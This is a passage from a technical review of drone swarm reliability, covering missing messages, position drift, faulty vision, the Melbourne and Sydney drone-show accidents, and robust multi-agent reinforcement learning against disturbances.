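The policy treats a zero as a measurement. If the input is a neighbour's position relative to the drone, zero means that the neighbour is in exactly the same spot. The traffic rule described earlier, with a radius of 10 metres and a constant of 0.5 per second, would then produce its strongest possible push, 5 metres per second, in no defined direction. If the input is a position on a map, zero puts the neighbour at the map's origin, which could be anywhere relative to the drone.

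A frozen value is correct at first and then gets steadily worse. If a neighbour is flying at 5 metres per second, its last reported position is off by 10 metres after two seconds. The old position still looks plausible, and the policy cannot distinguish it from a new one unless it also receives the age of the report.

Reporting a value as unknown requires an extra input that marks it as missing. A policy can then learn to slow down or keep its distance when the mark appears, but only if its training included dropouts. Otherwise, the mark is just another unfamiliar input. Hand-written rules can also fail if the software skips a neighbour whose position is missing, because the push away from that neighbour disappears and the drone flies as though the space were empty.

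Karakasis and Saad (2026), in *Latent Semantic State Estimation for Reliable Swarming of UAVs under Intermittent Connectivity*, compared replacing a missing message with a zero and replacing it with a prediction. Three simulated drones mapped an area together and sent each other summaries of their maps and tasks. Each also kept a memory of its past observations and messages. When a drone lost contact with both teammates, a network used this memory to predict the message it would have received. The prediction could affect the drone's steering, but the drone did not add it to its map, so a wrong prediction could not introduce errors there.

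The table gives averages over ten runs.

| Condition | Area covered | Collisions per run |
|---|---|---|
| All links working | 92.4% | 10.3 |
| Some links failing, missing messages predicted | 91.0% | 8.7 |
| Some links failing, predictions made without memory | 81.9% | 41.5 |
| No links at any time | 83.4% | 31.9 |
| Some links failing, zeros in place of missing messages | 70.3% | 54.9 |

Filling the gaps with zeros did more harm than cutting every link for the whole mission. The drones without links apparently still had the predictions. The networks also seem to have trained with predictions in the gaps, so zeros would have been unfamiliar as well as wrong. A network trained with zeros in the gaps might learn to treat them as missing data.

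Predicting messages worked about as well as having all the links. The difference in collisions between the first two rows is much smaller than the variation between runs, so it is not evidence that predicted messages are better than real ones. Coverage stayed between 90.9 and 92.6 per cent as the rate of sudden link failures rose from 0 to 50 per cent.

Most of these gaps were probably short, because the simulation determined at each time step whether a link would fail. In a long blackout, no real message would arrive to correct the predictions, so the row with no links is a better guide. The drones also collided about ten times per run even with every link working, which no operator of real aircraft could accept. The experiment is therefore good evidence about how to fill a gap, but it doesn't show much about whether such a swarm could fly safely.

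### Estimating position from motion alone

A drone that loses its position can keep estimating it by adding its own movements to the last known position, but small errors also add up.

For example, if a drone misjudges its tilt by a tenth of a degree, part of gravity looks like a sideways acceleration of about 0.017 metres per second squared. A constant acceleration error $a$ produces a position error of

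$$\tfrac{1}{2} a t^2$$

after $t$ seconds. This comes to about 0.9 metres after ten seconds, 31 metres after a minute and 770 metres after five minutes.

A sensor that measures speed over the ground, such as a downward-facing camera, slows this growth. With a constant speed error of 0.1 metres per second, the position error still grows without limit, reaching 6 metres after one minute and 30 metres after five. Two drones that started 10 metres apart, with speed errors of this size in opposite directions, could meet after 50 seconds while their estimates still put them 10 metres apart.

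### Missed and false detections in learned vision

Cameras can supply the missing positions, but many drones process camera images with neural networks, which can fail or be fooled. *Multi-Robot Coordination with Adversarial Perception* (Bahrami and Jafarnejadsani, 2025) examines how such errors affect coordination. In 16 laboratory experiments, two small quadrotors had to stay 0.9 metres apart while moving. Each used a learned object detector to find the same wheeled robot, calculated its own position relative to that robot and sent the result to the other drone. Between detections, a filter updated the position estimate using the drone's speed.

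The researchers corrupted the detections on one drone. In some experiments, the detector missed the robot part of the time. In others, the drone also received ten false detections, each a box slightly offset from the robot. The table shows how far the estimated spacing differed from the intended spacing, and the filter's total uncertainty, which is its running estimate of its own error.

| Detections on the affected drone | Error in spacing | Filter's total uncertainty |
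|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.06 m | 41 |
| 40% missed, in short gaps | 0.09 m | 75 |
| 40% missed, in longer gaps | 0.10 m | 213 |
| 80% missed, in short gaps | 0.10 m | 232 |
| 95% missed, in short gaps | 0.62 m | 1,985 |
| Ten false boxes, up to 45% out of place | 0.25 m | 46 |

With 80 per cent of the detections missing, the filter's uncertainty was more than five times its normal level, but the spacing was only 4 centimetres worse. With false boxes, the error was four times its normal size, but the uncertainty hardly changed. A drone can respond to rising uncertainty by slowing down or moving farther from its neighbours, but it would have had no such warning of the false boxes.

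When detections were missing, the affected drone hovered longer and drifted out of step with its partner. The false boxes gave its software more to process, which caused delays. In one experiment, the filter accepted a wrong box and the formation drifted badly.

Boxes up to 75 per cent out of place produced a slightly smaller spacing error (0.21 metres) than boxes up to 45 per cent out of place. The filter discards detections that are too far from the robot's predicted position, so it may have rejected more of the most misplaced boxes. Each setting had only one run, so the difference could be due to chance.

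Bahrami and Jafarnejadsani inserted all these errors by hand and used a motion-capture system in place of the drones' own speed measurements. They tested how a pair of drones reacts to faulty vision, but not how easily an attacker could cause the fault.

### Why extra drones are weak insurance

People often defend swarms on the grounds that losing a few drones does not matter. That is a good argument when the drones fail separately. Suppose each of ten drones has a 5 per cent chance of losing its position during a flight, independently of the others. The chance that three or more of them lose it is

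$$1 - 0.95^{10} - 10(0.05)(0.95)^9 - 45(0.05)^2(0.95)^8 \approx 1.2\%.$$

The chance that all ten lose it is about one in ten trillion.

Now suppose that the only threat is a jammer that covers the whole area and has a 5 per cent chance of being switched on. Each drone still has a 5 per cent chance of losing its position, and the average number that do so per flight is still half a drone. But all ten lose their positions together in 5 per cent of flights. Adding ten more drones would not reduce this risk, because the jammer would affect all twenty at once. The reliability figure for a single drone is therefore almost useless for estimating it.

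Events like this are common-cause failures. Yao and colleagues mention a drone show in Hong Kong where 46 drones crashed, which they attribute to jamming. A shared cause need not be hostile, since smooth sand or water can leave every drone without landmarks at once if they all navigate by camera.

### Keeping formation when every position is lost

If all the drones lose track of their own positions at once, they may still be able to measure where their neighbours are, which is called relative localisation. *Swarming Without an Anchor (SWA)* (Horyna, Jung and colleagues, 2025) uses it to hold a swarm together without messages between the drones. Each drone tracks its neighbours, works out where it should be relative to them and steers there. Height and heading come from other sensors.

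The drones' individual errors partly cancel, because a drone that starts to wander measures its neighbours as moving the other way and corrects its course. The errors that remain move the whole formation in one direction. Relative measurements cannot reveal this drift because the drones move together, just as comparing distances cannot reveal a shared false position.

Horyna and colleagues flew three drones outdoors and switched them all to this method at the same time. The drones held formation without colliding, but the formation drifted 100 metres and reached 7 metres per second. This may give drones in open country time to leave a jammed area, but the drift would be dangerous near buildings. The method assumes either that there are no obstacles or that a separate system avoids them.

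The flight did not test the neighbour sensors. The drones' relative positions came from satellite positions they shared, with noise added to imitate a laser scanner. A real jammer would have removed that data. The experiment is good evidence for the steering method, but in a complete system the drones would also have to detect their neighbours.

In simulation, Horyna and colleagues compared the method with four drones that each relied on its own sensors, using ten runs per method. The independent drones scattered, while those using the method kept formation and drifted more slowly. Eight drones drifted less than four, as averaging would predict. If the drones' errors are independent, the average error of eight should be about 30 per cent smaller than that of four.

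A larger swarm is also more likely to include a drone that recognises a landmark, and that drone could reveal the drift of the whole formation if it shared what it found. If each of ten drones had an independent 20 per cent chance of spotting a landmark, there would be an 89 per cent chance that at least one did. Over a featureless desert, they might all fail to find one.

In *Decentralized UAV Swarms for Ground Target Protection in GPS- and Communication-Denied Environments* (Silveria, Marques de Araujo and colleagues, 2026), three small quadrotors flying indoors kept an evenly spaced ring around a moving ground vehicle, using only relative measurements and no messages. The aircraft were too small to carry the real sensors, so the measurements again came from a substitute, a motion-capture system with added noise. The researchers also assumed that each drone had an unlimited, unobstructed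 field of view. Real sensors often lose neighbours that pass behind a tree or fly too high or too low.

### Flying with only the sensors on board

Choi, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Communication-Free Collective Navigation for a Swarm of UAVs*, went further by putting the sensors on the aircraft. Their drones use LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses, and exchange no messages. One drone has the route and leads, while the others are not told the destination or which drone is the leader. A learned policy keeps each follower close to its neighbours and clear of obstacles, so the group follows the leader.

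The policy receives the follower's speed, orientation and LiDAR detections, but not its position. The researchers left position out so that the policy would not memorise a particular map. As a side effect, a false satellite position cannot directly mislead a follower. Training also included delays, measurement errors, blocked views and the sensor's limited field of view, so it covered cases where neighbours disappeared from view.

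In simulation, a leader and four followers reached the destination without a collision in 97 per cent of trials among dense pillars and 72 per cent in a realistic forest. The best of three other methods succeeded in 31 per cent of the forest trials. Among the dense pillars, where the narrowest gaps were 5 metres, success fell as followers were added, to 88 per cent with six, 56 per cent with eight and 46 per cent with ten.

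The decline comes mainly from the LiDAR's limited vertical view, which covers only 7 degrees below the horizontal and 52 degrees above it. The followers stay at similar heights to keep one another in view, so the group spreads sideways as it grows. With ten followers, it was about 4.6 metres across, which barely fits through a 5-metre gap. The policy had also trained with only four followers.

Another simulation shows that followers need to keep their neighbours in view. When the researchers removed the reward for stable flight from training, the success rate fell from 100 to 11 per cent even without obstacles, because the followers drifted up or down until their neighbours left the sensor's field of view.

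Choi and colleagues then flew five real drones in two indoor and three outdoor settings, including a small wood, without a collision. This is the strongest flight evidence of the group, because the drones found their neighbours with their own sensors. But they flew only once in each setting. A swarm that failed 28 per cent of the time, as this one did in the simulated forest, would still complete all five flights about 19 per cent of the time.

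The drones also needed reflective tape on every side to recognise each other, and they could not do so reliably beyond about 10 metres. Within the sensor's field of view, they detected every neighbour, and 99.2 per cent of their detections were correct. An unfamiliar aircraft without the tape would at best appear as an obstacle. All five drones depend on the same kind of sensor, so thick fog could blind them all at once, just as a jammer can deprive a whole swarm of satellite positioning.

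## What two drone-show accidents reveal

Strong wind can affect every drone in a swarm at once. In July 2023, it brought down most of the 500 drones in a Melbourne show. In May 2026, 89 of about 1,000 drones fell during a show in Sydney, and investigators have not yet established why. Investigators found no sign of an attack in Melbourne, and the Sydney operator has reported none so far. The accidents show what happens when hundreds of closely spaced aircraft leave the conditions they were set up for. They are not evidence of how neural networks fail, because both swarms flew paths planned before takeoff and neither used a learned policy.

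### Melbourne, 14 July 2023

The Melbourne show was planned for the air above Victoria Harbour, in Docklands, before a football match. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) gives the official account in *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025), its final report. Each drone weighed 725 grams, measured 36 centimetres across and followed a list of points to reach at set times. Drones could be as little as 1.5 metres apart, and they had no sensors to detect each other. A fixed receiver nearby helped cut their satellite positioning errors from several metres to centimetres.

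Accurate positioning is little help to a drone that cannot reach the place where it should be. The manufacturer's wind limit was 8 metres per second. The software on the pilot's computer marked a drone as "too far" when it was more than 0.8 metres from its target. If the 1.5-metre spacing is the distance between centres, two neighbours drifting towards each other would touch after

$$\frac{1.5 - 0.36}{2} = 0.57 \text{ metres}$$

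each, before either one triggered the warning.

The drones took off into ten layers of 50, and wind varies with height and from one gust to the next, so it could have pushed them unequally and changed their spacing. A wind that pushed every drone equally would preserve the spacing, much as a shared position error does. The timeline comes largely from a recording of the pilot's screen.

| Time | Event |
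|---|---|
| 18:30:15 | The pilot gives the launch command, which starts a ten-second countdown. |
| About 18:30:40 | The computer shows errors for 45 drones. Another 78 follow in the next 30 seconds. |
| 18:31:11 | The swarm automatically starts moving towards the show area. Within 30 seconds, more than half the drones have errors. |
| 18:31:33 | The pilot sees drones at the top falling into one another. |
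| 18:31:43 | The pilot tries to make the swarm hold position, but has not selected any drones, so the command fails. |
| 18:31:48 | A second attempt reaches every connected drone. The first autopilot failure appears. |
| 18:32:24 | The pilot tells the copilot to shut off the motors of a drone that is flying away. |
| 18:32:30 to 18:32:50 | The computer loses contact with almost 400 drones. |
| About 18:40 | The last working drone returns. |

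As the swarm moved out, the highest wind speed the drones reported rose from 8.3 to 18.5 metres per second in 40 seconds. Wind force grows roughly with the square of wind speed, so the wind pushes about five times as hard at 18.5 as at 8.3.

The drones leaned into the wind to hold their positions. Flight logs show motors at full power and tilts of up to 53 degrees. At that angle, only about 60 per cent of a drone's thrust holds it up, because $\cos 53^\circ \approx 0.60$, so it needs thrust of about 1.7 times its weight to maintain height. The manufacturer concluded that the motors could not provide enough lift. Of the 500 drones, 427 descended into the harbour, and divers recovered 236 of those. Nobody was hurt.

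The ATSB also looked for signs of interference. The positions on the pilot's computer matched footage from security cameras, which ruled out false satellite positions. The drones received no unexplained commands. An intruder who had given them new destinations would probably not have caused "too far" errors, because the drones would have been where their instructions sent them.

### Warnings before takeoff

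Nobody had measured the wind at the show's altitude. The night before, the crew flew ten drones, mainly to check for radio interference. The wind was already above the limit, so the pilot cut the test back to a short hover at 10 metres.

On the day of the show, the pilot had to raise it to clear the mast of a moored boat, and used a virtual preview to check the new paths. ATSB does not say whether the preview included wind. If it did not, the pilot could use it to check that the planned paths stayed apart, but not whether the drones could follow them in the wind.

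The ground readings did give some warning. The last one, 13 minutes before launch, was 7 metres per second, just below the limit, and the pilot remarked that the wind was likely to be stronger higher up. A common rule of thumb for open country is that wind speed increases with the seventh root of height. If the crew took the reading 2 metres above the ground, the rule gives a wind at 100 metres of

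$$7 \times \left(\frac{100}{2}\right)^{1/7} \approx 12 \text{ metres per second}.$$

Buildings and gusts make real wind less regular than this rule assumes, but by the rule, the ground reading would have had to be below about 4.6 metres per second to keep the wind at 100 metres within the limit. The operator's wind plan allowed a launch at up to 7.9 metres per second; the operator had raised it from 7.2 about five weeks earlier. If the crew measured wind on the ground, the new figure left almost no allowance for stronger wind at height.

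The same revision of the plan introduced a better check, the option of sending up a single drone to test the wind in the show area. The operator had not added this option to the crews' checklists, and the pilot did not know about it. The ATSB considers it highly likely that a test flight would have met the same conditions as the swarm and confirmed that the show could not go ahead.

The pilot also had little time to think about the wind. Moving the show took 18 of the last 30 minutes, although someone familiar with the task could have done it in about five. The harbour was closed to boats for only 15 minutes, and the client and the operator's new executives were waiting. The company had never cancelled a show because of wind. When the copilot read out the last checklist item, about the pilot's confidence, the pilot answered "terrified", and the launch went ahead a minute later.

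The zone that kept the public at a distance also depended on the wind limit, because its required size was calculated from how far a drone could travel in the strongest permitted wind. For a show at a height of about 120 metres, the required distance was 70 metres, but the pilot's zone left only 47 to 54 metres to a public jetty. The wind that brought the drones down also increased how far they could travel before landing. At twice the wind limit and at the height of this show, the required distance would have been more than 100 metres. ATSB could not determine whether any drone left the zone.

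### The wind speed on the screen

Once the drones were airborne, the crew could see the missing wind measurement on screen. The software estimated the wind from the drones' tilt, motor speed and distance from their planned positions, and displayed the highest value in the top right corner. The readout reached 8 metres per second about ten seconds after the launch command and 9.9 metres per second ten seconds later.

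Neither the pilot nor the copilot knew the readout existed. It was part of a new software version that the operator received with its second batch of drones in April 2023. The operator had given its pilots no formal training on that version. New software did not trigger a proficiency check, and this pilot's next one was not due until October 2024. The copilot's job after takeoff was to watch the sky. The software also gave no sound or other alert when the number passed the limit.

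An alarm at the wind limit would have come about 40 seconds before the swarm started moving out over the harbour. Both crew members told investigators that they would have ended the show if they had known the wind was too strong. The ATSB lists the missing alarm as something that increased the risk, not as a cause of the accident, because nobody can tell whether an alarm would have drawn the crew's attention to both the readout and the excess wind. This caution is fair for a small flashing number, but the crew would not have needed to know about the readout to understand a message that stated the measured speed and the limit in words.

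The crew did notice the other warnings, but those appeared in a separate box for each affected drone, coloured by urgency. "Too far" was in the least urgent group, and the pilot was supposed to intervene only if the drone kept getting farther from its target. That rule makes sense when one drone drifts, but when more than 100 drones have errors within a minute, the errors almost certainly share a cause. The pilot had to work that out because the display didn't show it.

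A simple count of the drones out of position could have raised the alarm. Suppose that in good conditions each of the 500 drones has an independent 1 per cent chance of being out of position at any moment. On average five would be out of position, and the chance of 20 or more would be less than one in a million. An alarm set at 20 would rarely be false, and at Docklands it would have sounded within about 15 seconds of the first takeoff.

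The operator now requires two approved pilots at every show and has added points in the launch sequence where the crew can stop. It now also checks the wind at show height, and the investigators closed that part of the case, according to ATSB's *No trigger in key operational documents to use weather drone*. The manufacturer said it could add a wind alarm and was considering one, but had not committed to it when the final report came out.

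### Fallback modes that conflict

Drones usually have a few simple emergency modes. Each of the Docklands drones could hold its position, return to the launch site or land directly below. A drone that crossed the geofence, a virtual boundary around the show, would turn back automatically. If it failed to get back inside, its motors would shut off.

| Response | For a drone flying alone | For a drone in a dense swarm |
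|---|---|---|
| Hold position | Gives the pilot time to decide | May block drones that are returning or landing |
| Return to launch | Brings the drone home | Sends many drones towards the same area without sensors to avoid each other |
| Land | Gets the drone down quickly | May take it through the layers below |
| Shut off motors | Stops it flying farther away | May drop it onto other drones |

The ATSB explains that ordering the whole swarm to return would probably have caused multiple collisions, so pilots preferred to use that command only for single drones or small groups. In a normal show, the drones fly home along paths timed to keep them apart, but an emergency return does not follow that timing.

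The risk grows quickly with the size of the swarm. If any two drones have a 1 in 100,000 chance of colliding during an emergency return, ten drones, which form 45 pairs, would have a collision about once in 2,200 returns. With 500 drones there are 124,750 pairs, and each return would cause an average of 1.25 collisions. This is a rough estimate, because pairs that start far apart may be less likely to meet. Still, a test with ten drones would reveal very little about the danger to 500. The operator's manual nevertheless listed commanding the whole swarm to return as a possible response to events such as a fire on the ground.

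Drones can also collide if they switch to different modes. When one drone is 1.5 metres above another, the gap stays the same if both land at 1 metre per second, but if only the upper one lands while the other holds its position, they touch in about 1.4 seconds. When the Docklands computer lost contact with most of the swarm, many drones were holding position, some were trying to return and others were landing.

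Holding position was a reasonable choice because it avoids sending hundreds of drones across each other's paths, but the drones could no longer do it in that wind. Levelling out and drifting would have needed less power, but the geofence was only 8 to 15 metres beyond the show area, and a drone carried at 18.5 metres per second would cover that distance in less than a second. By then, the crew probably had no command that would have saved most of the swarm, so the best time to stop was before the drones left the launch area.

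### Sydney, 25 May 2026

The Sydney drones were performing over Cockle Bay, in Darling Harbour, as part of the Vivid festival. ATSB (2026), which is investigating the accident, records 89 drones lost and no injuries. According to Cove (2026), in *Vivid Sydney drone shows cancelled after Cockle Bay crash*, 83 fell into the harbour and six landed on nearby ground and structures, including a bridge. The organisers replaced the remaining drone shows with fireworks.

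So far, the only explanation comes from Skymagic, the company that ran the show. Skymagic blames an unforeseen change in radio frequency that made the drones' positions less accurate, according to SBS News' *The 'anomaly' that derailed Vivid Sydney's biggest-ever drone show*. It says some drones then started emergency landings, while others reached the geofence and shut down. The company had seen no such problem in rehearsal or in the checks just before takeoff. Nelson (2026), in *Earth-Bound*, reports that its head of operations said early indications showed no foul play, but that the company was still investigating all possibilities.

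Skymagic's explanation is plausible. If the drones relied on radio corrections like those used in Melbourne, losing those corrections could have increased position errors from centimetres to metres. But Skymagic has not publicly identified which signal changed, what changed it or why most of the drones stayed in the air. The ATSB lists the accident under "datalink", among other categories, but this is weak support for the explanation because it used the same label for Docklands, where the cause was wind.

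Accounts also differ on how close the drones came to people. The organisers said none landed outside the exclusion zone, according to 1News' *Drone show fail at Sydney light spectacular brings safety risk* (2026). Skymagic said none left the show's safety boundary. But a witness quoted by Nelson said he heard drones smash onto a concrete marina and that one fell within metres of people he was with. He said the drones looked well outside their flying area.

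Some of this may be compatible. A drone that shuts down at the geofence keeps moving forward as it falls. If it were 50 metres up and travelling horizontally at 10 metres per second, it could land about 32 metres beyond the fence, ignoring air resistance. An exclusion zone should cover that distance, so a drone could hit the marina without leaving the zone. But then members of the public should not have been within metres of the impact.

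Skymagic's explanation also casts doubt on its assurance that no drone crossed the boundary. A geofence normally depends on a drone's own estimate of its position. If that estimate is 10 metres off, the drone may shut down 10 metres too late, while its log shows it stopping at the fence. Video from the ground would be better evidence of where the drones went. The ATSB planned to review video and flight data and expected to finish in the last quarter of 2026, but has not yet published its findings.

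## Training teams to withstand disturbance

Designers can train a learned policy for bad conditions, whereas a path planned before takeoff stays the same whatever the wind. They can add gusts, false positions or misbehaving teammates to the simulator, so that training covers situations it would otherwise miss. The benefit to the team depends largely on how they choose the disturbances.

### Average results and worst results

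Robust training usually aims for

$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{u \in U} J(\pi, u),$$

where $J(\pi, u)$ is the team's expected total reward with policy $\pi$ under disturbance $u$, and $U$ is the uncertainty set. In words: find the disturbance in the set that hurts each policy most, then choose the policy that does best under its own worst disturbance.

Suppose a delivery team can fly in a tight formation, fly in a loose one or stay on the ground, with these rewards:

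| | Calm | Gusts | Storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tight formation | 100 | 20 | −100 |
| Loose formation | 80 | 70 | −50 |
| Stay on the ground | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the uncertainty set contains only calm air and gusts, the worst results are 20, 70 and 0, so the loose formation is the robust choice.

Random variation of conditions, often called domain randomisation, instead trains the policy to do well on average. It draws the weather for each training run from a distribution. If one run in ten has gusts and the rest are calm, the tight formation averages 92 and the loose one 79, so training favours the tight formation even though it does badly in every gust. The loose formation has the better average only if more than 29 per cent of runs have gusts.

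Random variation works well when the designers know roughly how often each condition occurs and can accept an occasional bad flight. Worst-case training doesn't need those frequencies, but its result depends heavily on which conditions the designers include. If they include storms, staying on the ground becomes the robust choice, however rare storms are.

### The training loop

Real problems have too many policies and disturbances to put in a table, so the training algorithm searches for both in turn:

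1. It holds the team's policy fixed and looks for a disturbance in $U$ that lowers the reward.
2. It runs the team in the simulator with that disturbance.
3. It adjusts the policy to earn more under those conditions.
4. It goes back to step 1, because a different disturbance may now be the most harmful.

Step 1 is a random draw when training uses random variation, but in worst-case training it can be a separate learning problem. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* describes an early version for single simulated robots, in which a second learner pushed the robot and earned rewards for destabilising it. Robots trained this way coped better with changed conditions, and they also performed better than ordinarily trained robots when nothing was pushing them.

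### Small changes in other agents' actions

*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Minimax Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2019) applied the worst-case idea to teams. Its algorithm, M3DDPG, builds on MADDPG, whose central critic takes in every agent's action. M3DDPG can therefore estimate how agent $i$ would fare if the others acted differently, and it trains agent $i$ as if they had all acted in the most harmful way.

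Finding the most harmful combination exactly would take too much computing, so M3DDPG takes one small step in a harmful direction. In one version, it changes the action $a_j$ of each other agent by

$$\hat{\epsilon}_j = -\alpha_j\,\lVert a_j \rVert\,\frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert}, \qquad g = \nabla_{a_j} Q_i.$$

The slope $g$ points in the direction that would help agent $i$ most, so the minus sign makes the change harmful. The constant $\alpha_j$ sets the size of the change. When $\alpha_j$ is 0.1, a command to fly at 2 metres per second changes by 0.2 metres per second. The algorithm is ordinary MADDPG when $\alpha_j$ is zero, and the agents may not learn a good policy if it is too large.

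In four small games that mixed cooperation and competition, M3DDPG agents beat MADDPG agents in either role. The researchers then froze both sets of agents and trained new opponents from scratch to disrupt them. The M3DDPG agents kept a higher reward in all four games. This is good evidence because training new opponents could expose weaknesses that the original training had missed.

The single small step is also the method's main weakness, because it may miss a more harmful action (*ROMAX*, 2021). M3DDPG can prepare an agent for a teammate that brakes slightly late, but a small step would not produce one that turns round and flies at the agent. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their agents may still do badly against opponents with drastically different strategies.

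### False observations in training

*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Uncertainty* (He, Han and colleagues, 2023) pairs each agent with its own attacker. The attacker knows the true state and shows the agent a false one within a set distance of it. The attacker gains whatever the agent loses. The goal of training is a robust equilibrium, in which no agent or attacker can do better by changing only its own policy.

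The paper illustrates this with a game in which two players each choose 0 or 1. In one state the players score a point if their choices match, and in the other if their choices differ. The state changes only when they score. With a discount $\gamma$ of 0.99, scoring at every step is worth $1/(1-0.99) = 100$.

The players can achieve this if one always chooses 1 and the other chooses according to the state. But if an attacker always shows the second player the wrong state, the team never scores. In the robust equilibrium, both players choose at random, so whatever they observe, they score half the time, which is worth 50.

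That protection lowers the players' reward when observations are usually correct. If the second player's observation is wrong with probability $p$ at each step, the ordinary policy earns $100(1-p)$ on average, so it beats the robust one as long as observations are wrong less than half the time. With one wrong observation in ten, the players would earn 90 with the ordinary policy and 50 with the robust one.

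He and colleagues also tested a version for larger problems against MADDPG and M3DDPG in five simulated games. With attackers present, it earned the highest average reward under both kinds of noise in four games and under one kind in the fifth. With accurate observations, it came first in only one game. The attackers came from the robust policies' own training, so only those policies had trained against them. Newly trained attackers would have been a harder test.

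*What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* (Han, Su and colleagues, 2022) proves that some games with falsified observations have no robust equilibrium. He and colleagues give conditions under which one does exist. Han and colleagues look instead for the policy with the highest expected reward in the worst case, which they prove always exists.

### Penalties for abrupt changes

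Another approach is to make the policy less sensitive to its inputs. Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, do this with a method called ERNIE. For each observation $o$, it searches for the small error $\delta$ that changes the policy's output most, and adds a penalty for that change:

$$R(o) = \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon} D\big(\pi(o+\delta),\, \pi(o)\big).$$

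$D$ measures the difference between the two outputs. Training balances this penalty against the team's reward, so the policy learns to respond smoothly where doing so loses little reward.

Smoothness limits the damage from false observations. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the action probabilities change by at most $L$ per unit of error. Bukharin and colleagues prove that errors of size up to $\epsilon$ then change the expected total reward by no more than

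$$\frac{2L\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

This guarantee is weak over long tasks. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the total reward lies between −100 and 100. If each error shifts the action probabilities by at most 0.001 in total, the bound allows a loss of 20. If the shift is 0.01, the bound is 200, which is already the largest possible loss.

The experiments are more encouraging. The researchers trained four sets of traffic lights in normal conditions, then changed the cars' speed, the traffic flow, the road layout and the accuracy of the observations. ERNIE held up better than ordinary training under each change. Training with random errors instead of the worst ones worked well when the test used similar random errors, but poorly when the cars' speed changed. Across ten training runs of each method, the best runs performed equally well, and ERNIE's advantage came from having fewer bad runs.

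Searching for the worst error can make training unstable, because a small change in the error may require a large change in the policy. ERNIE therefore calculates how each policy update would change the error and takes that change into account.

Smoothness suits some decisions better than others. A drone should usually fly at almost the same speed whether its neighbour is 20 or 20.1 metres away. But to steer round a mast, it must clearly choose one side. If its steering angle changes smoothly from hard left to hard right as the mast's position shifts, there must be some position at which the drone steers straight ahead. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that real environments are not smooth everywhere, and suggest adjusting the smoothness penalty to the situation.

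### Guarantees from robust Markov games

Robust Markov games provide a mathematical theory of this kind of training. A Markov game is like a Dec-POMDP, except that each agent can have its own reward and, in the basic version, knows the state. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty* studies a robust version in which agents may not know each other's rewards exactly. *Sample-Efficient Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in the Face of Environmental Uncertainty* (Shi, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2024) deals with uncertainty about how the world responds to the agents' actions.

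In the model, agent $i$ chooses a number $\sigma_i$ and prepares for any case where up to that share of the probability moves to other outcomes. For example, suppose a manoeuvre succeeds 95 per cent of the time, and the team earns 10 points if it succeeds and loses 20 if it fails. Its expected value is 8.5. With $\sigma_i = 0.1$, the worst case is a success rate of 85 per cent, which lowers the expected value to 5.5.

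Shi and colleagues show why robustness matters with a game between a fisherman and an enforcement agency. They solved the ordinary game for two cities that differed only in one parameter, which was 0.049 in one and 0.051 in the other. The solution led to no punishments in one city and to the fisherman losing his licence in the other. The robust solution was the same in both.

Their algorithm finds an approximate robust equilibrium, in which no agent can improve its own worst-case result by more than $\varepsilon$ by changing its policy alone. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of simulated samples that guarantees this with high probability is

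$$\frac{S H^3 \prod_i A_i}{\varepsilon^2}\,\min\Big\{H,\ \frac{1}{\min_i \sigma_i}\Big\},$$

where $S$ is the number of states, $H$ the number of steps and $A_i$ the number of actions open to agent $i$. Halving $\varepsilon$ quadruples the number of samples.

The number of samples needed depends most on the product of the agents' action counts. Five drones with five moves each have 3,125 joint actions, and ten drones have about 9.8 million. The number of states also grows rapidly with the number of drones. If each drone can occupy 10,000 positions, five drones have $10^{20}$ combinations of positions. Robustness doesn't increase the number of samples needed, since the best comparable result for ordinary games requires at least as many.

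Shi and colleagues also prove a lower limit that depends on the largest single action count instead of the product of all the agents' action counts. For ten drones with five moves each, that factor is 5 instead of 9.8 million, so their results leave a large gap between what is sufficient and what is necessary. In *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games*, Gai and Shi (2026) have since avoided the exponential growth with the number of agents, even when the number of states is large or infinite. Their method uses linear function approximation, which represents the problem with a limited number of features instead of a separate entry for every state.

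These guarantees concern stability, and a stable team may still perform badly. In the earlier example of two drones carrying a beam, both drones waiting is an equilibrium because a drone that lifts alone does worse than one that waits, even though lifting together would be best. The theory also lets each agent prepare for a different worst case, so agents with different rewards may plan for conditions that cannot occur together.

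### Drones on crossing routes

Zongo and colleagues applied worst-case training to delivery drones that receive false satellite positions. In their simulation, drones fly along two fixed routes, each about 10 kilometres long, which cross at one point and merge at another. The drones can keep apart only by changing speed. Once a second, each drone slows down by 2.57 metres per second, speeds up by the same amount or holds its speed. It cruises at 20 metres per second and takes into account up to five other aircraft within 500 metres.

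Every drone runs the same policy on its own observations. The reward includes penalties for flying close to other aircraft, a much larger penalty for coming within 100 metres, and a small one for changing speed. The simulator calculates the reward from true positions, so a drone is penalised for flying too close even if its own data show a safe separation.

At each step, the drone receives a false picture of the traffic with probability $R$ and an accurate one otherwise. *Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the same model, called R-contamination, for uncertainty about how the world behaves. Zongo and colleagues allow errors of up to 60 metres in each horizontal direction, 2 metres per second in speed and 5 degrees in heading. If two drones' positions are wrong by 60 metres in opposite directions, their apparent spacing can be off by 120 metres, which is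 more than the distance that counts as a near-collision.

The researchers first train an ordinary policy on accurate observations and freeze a copy of it and its critic as a "teacher". They then train a new policy with $R$ varying from 0 to 50 per cent, generating the false observations by applying the worst-case formula described earlier to the teacher's critic. Freezing the critic keeps the attack consistent as the new policy learns, but the attack may miss weaknesses that only the new policy has.

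Two penalties guide the new policy, both based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ:

$$L_{\text{inv}} = \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid S)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid \Xi)\big)\big], \qquad L_{\text{anchor}} = \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\bar{\pi}(\cdot \mid S)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid S)\big)\big].$$

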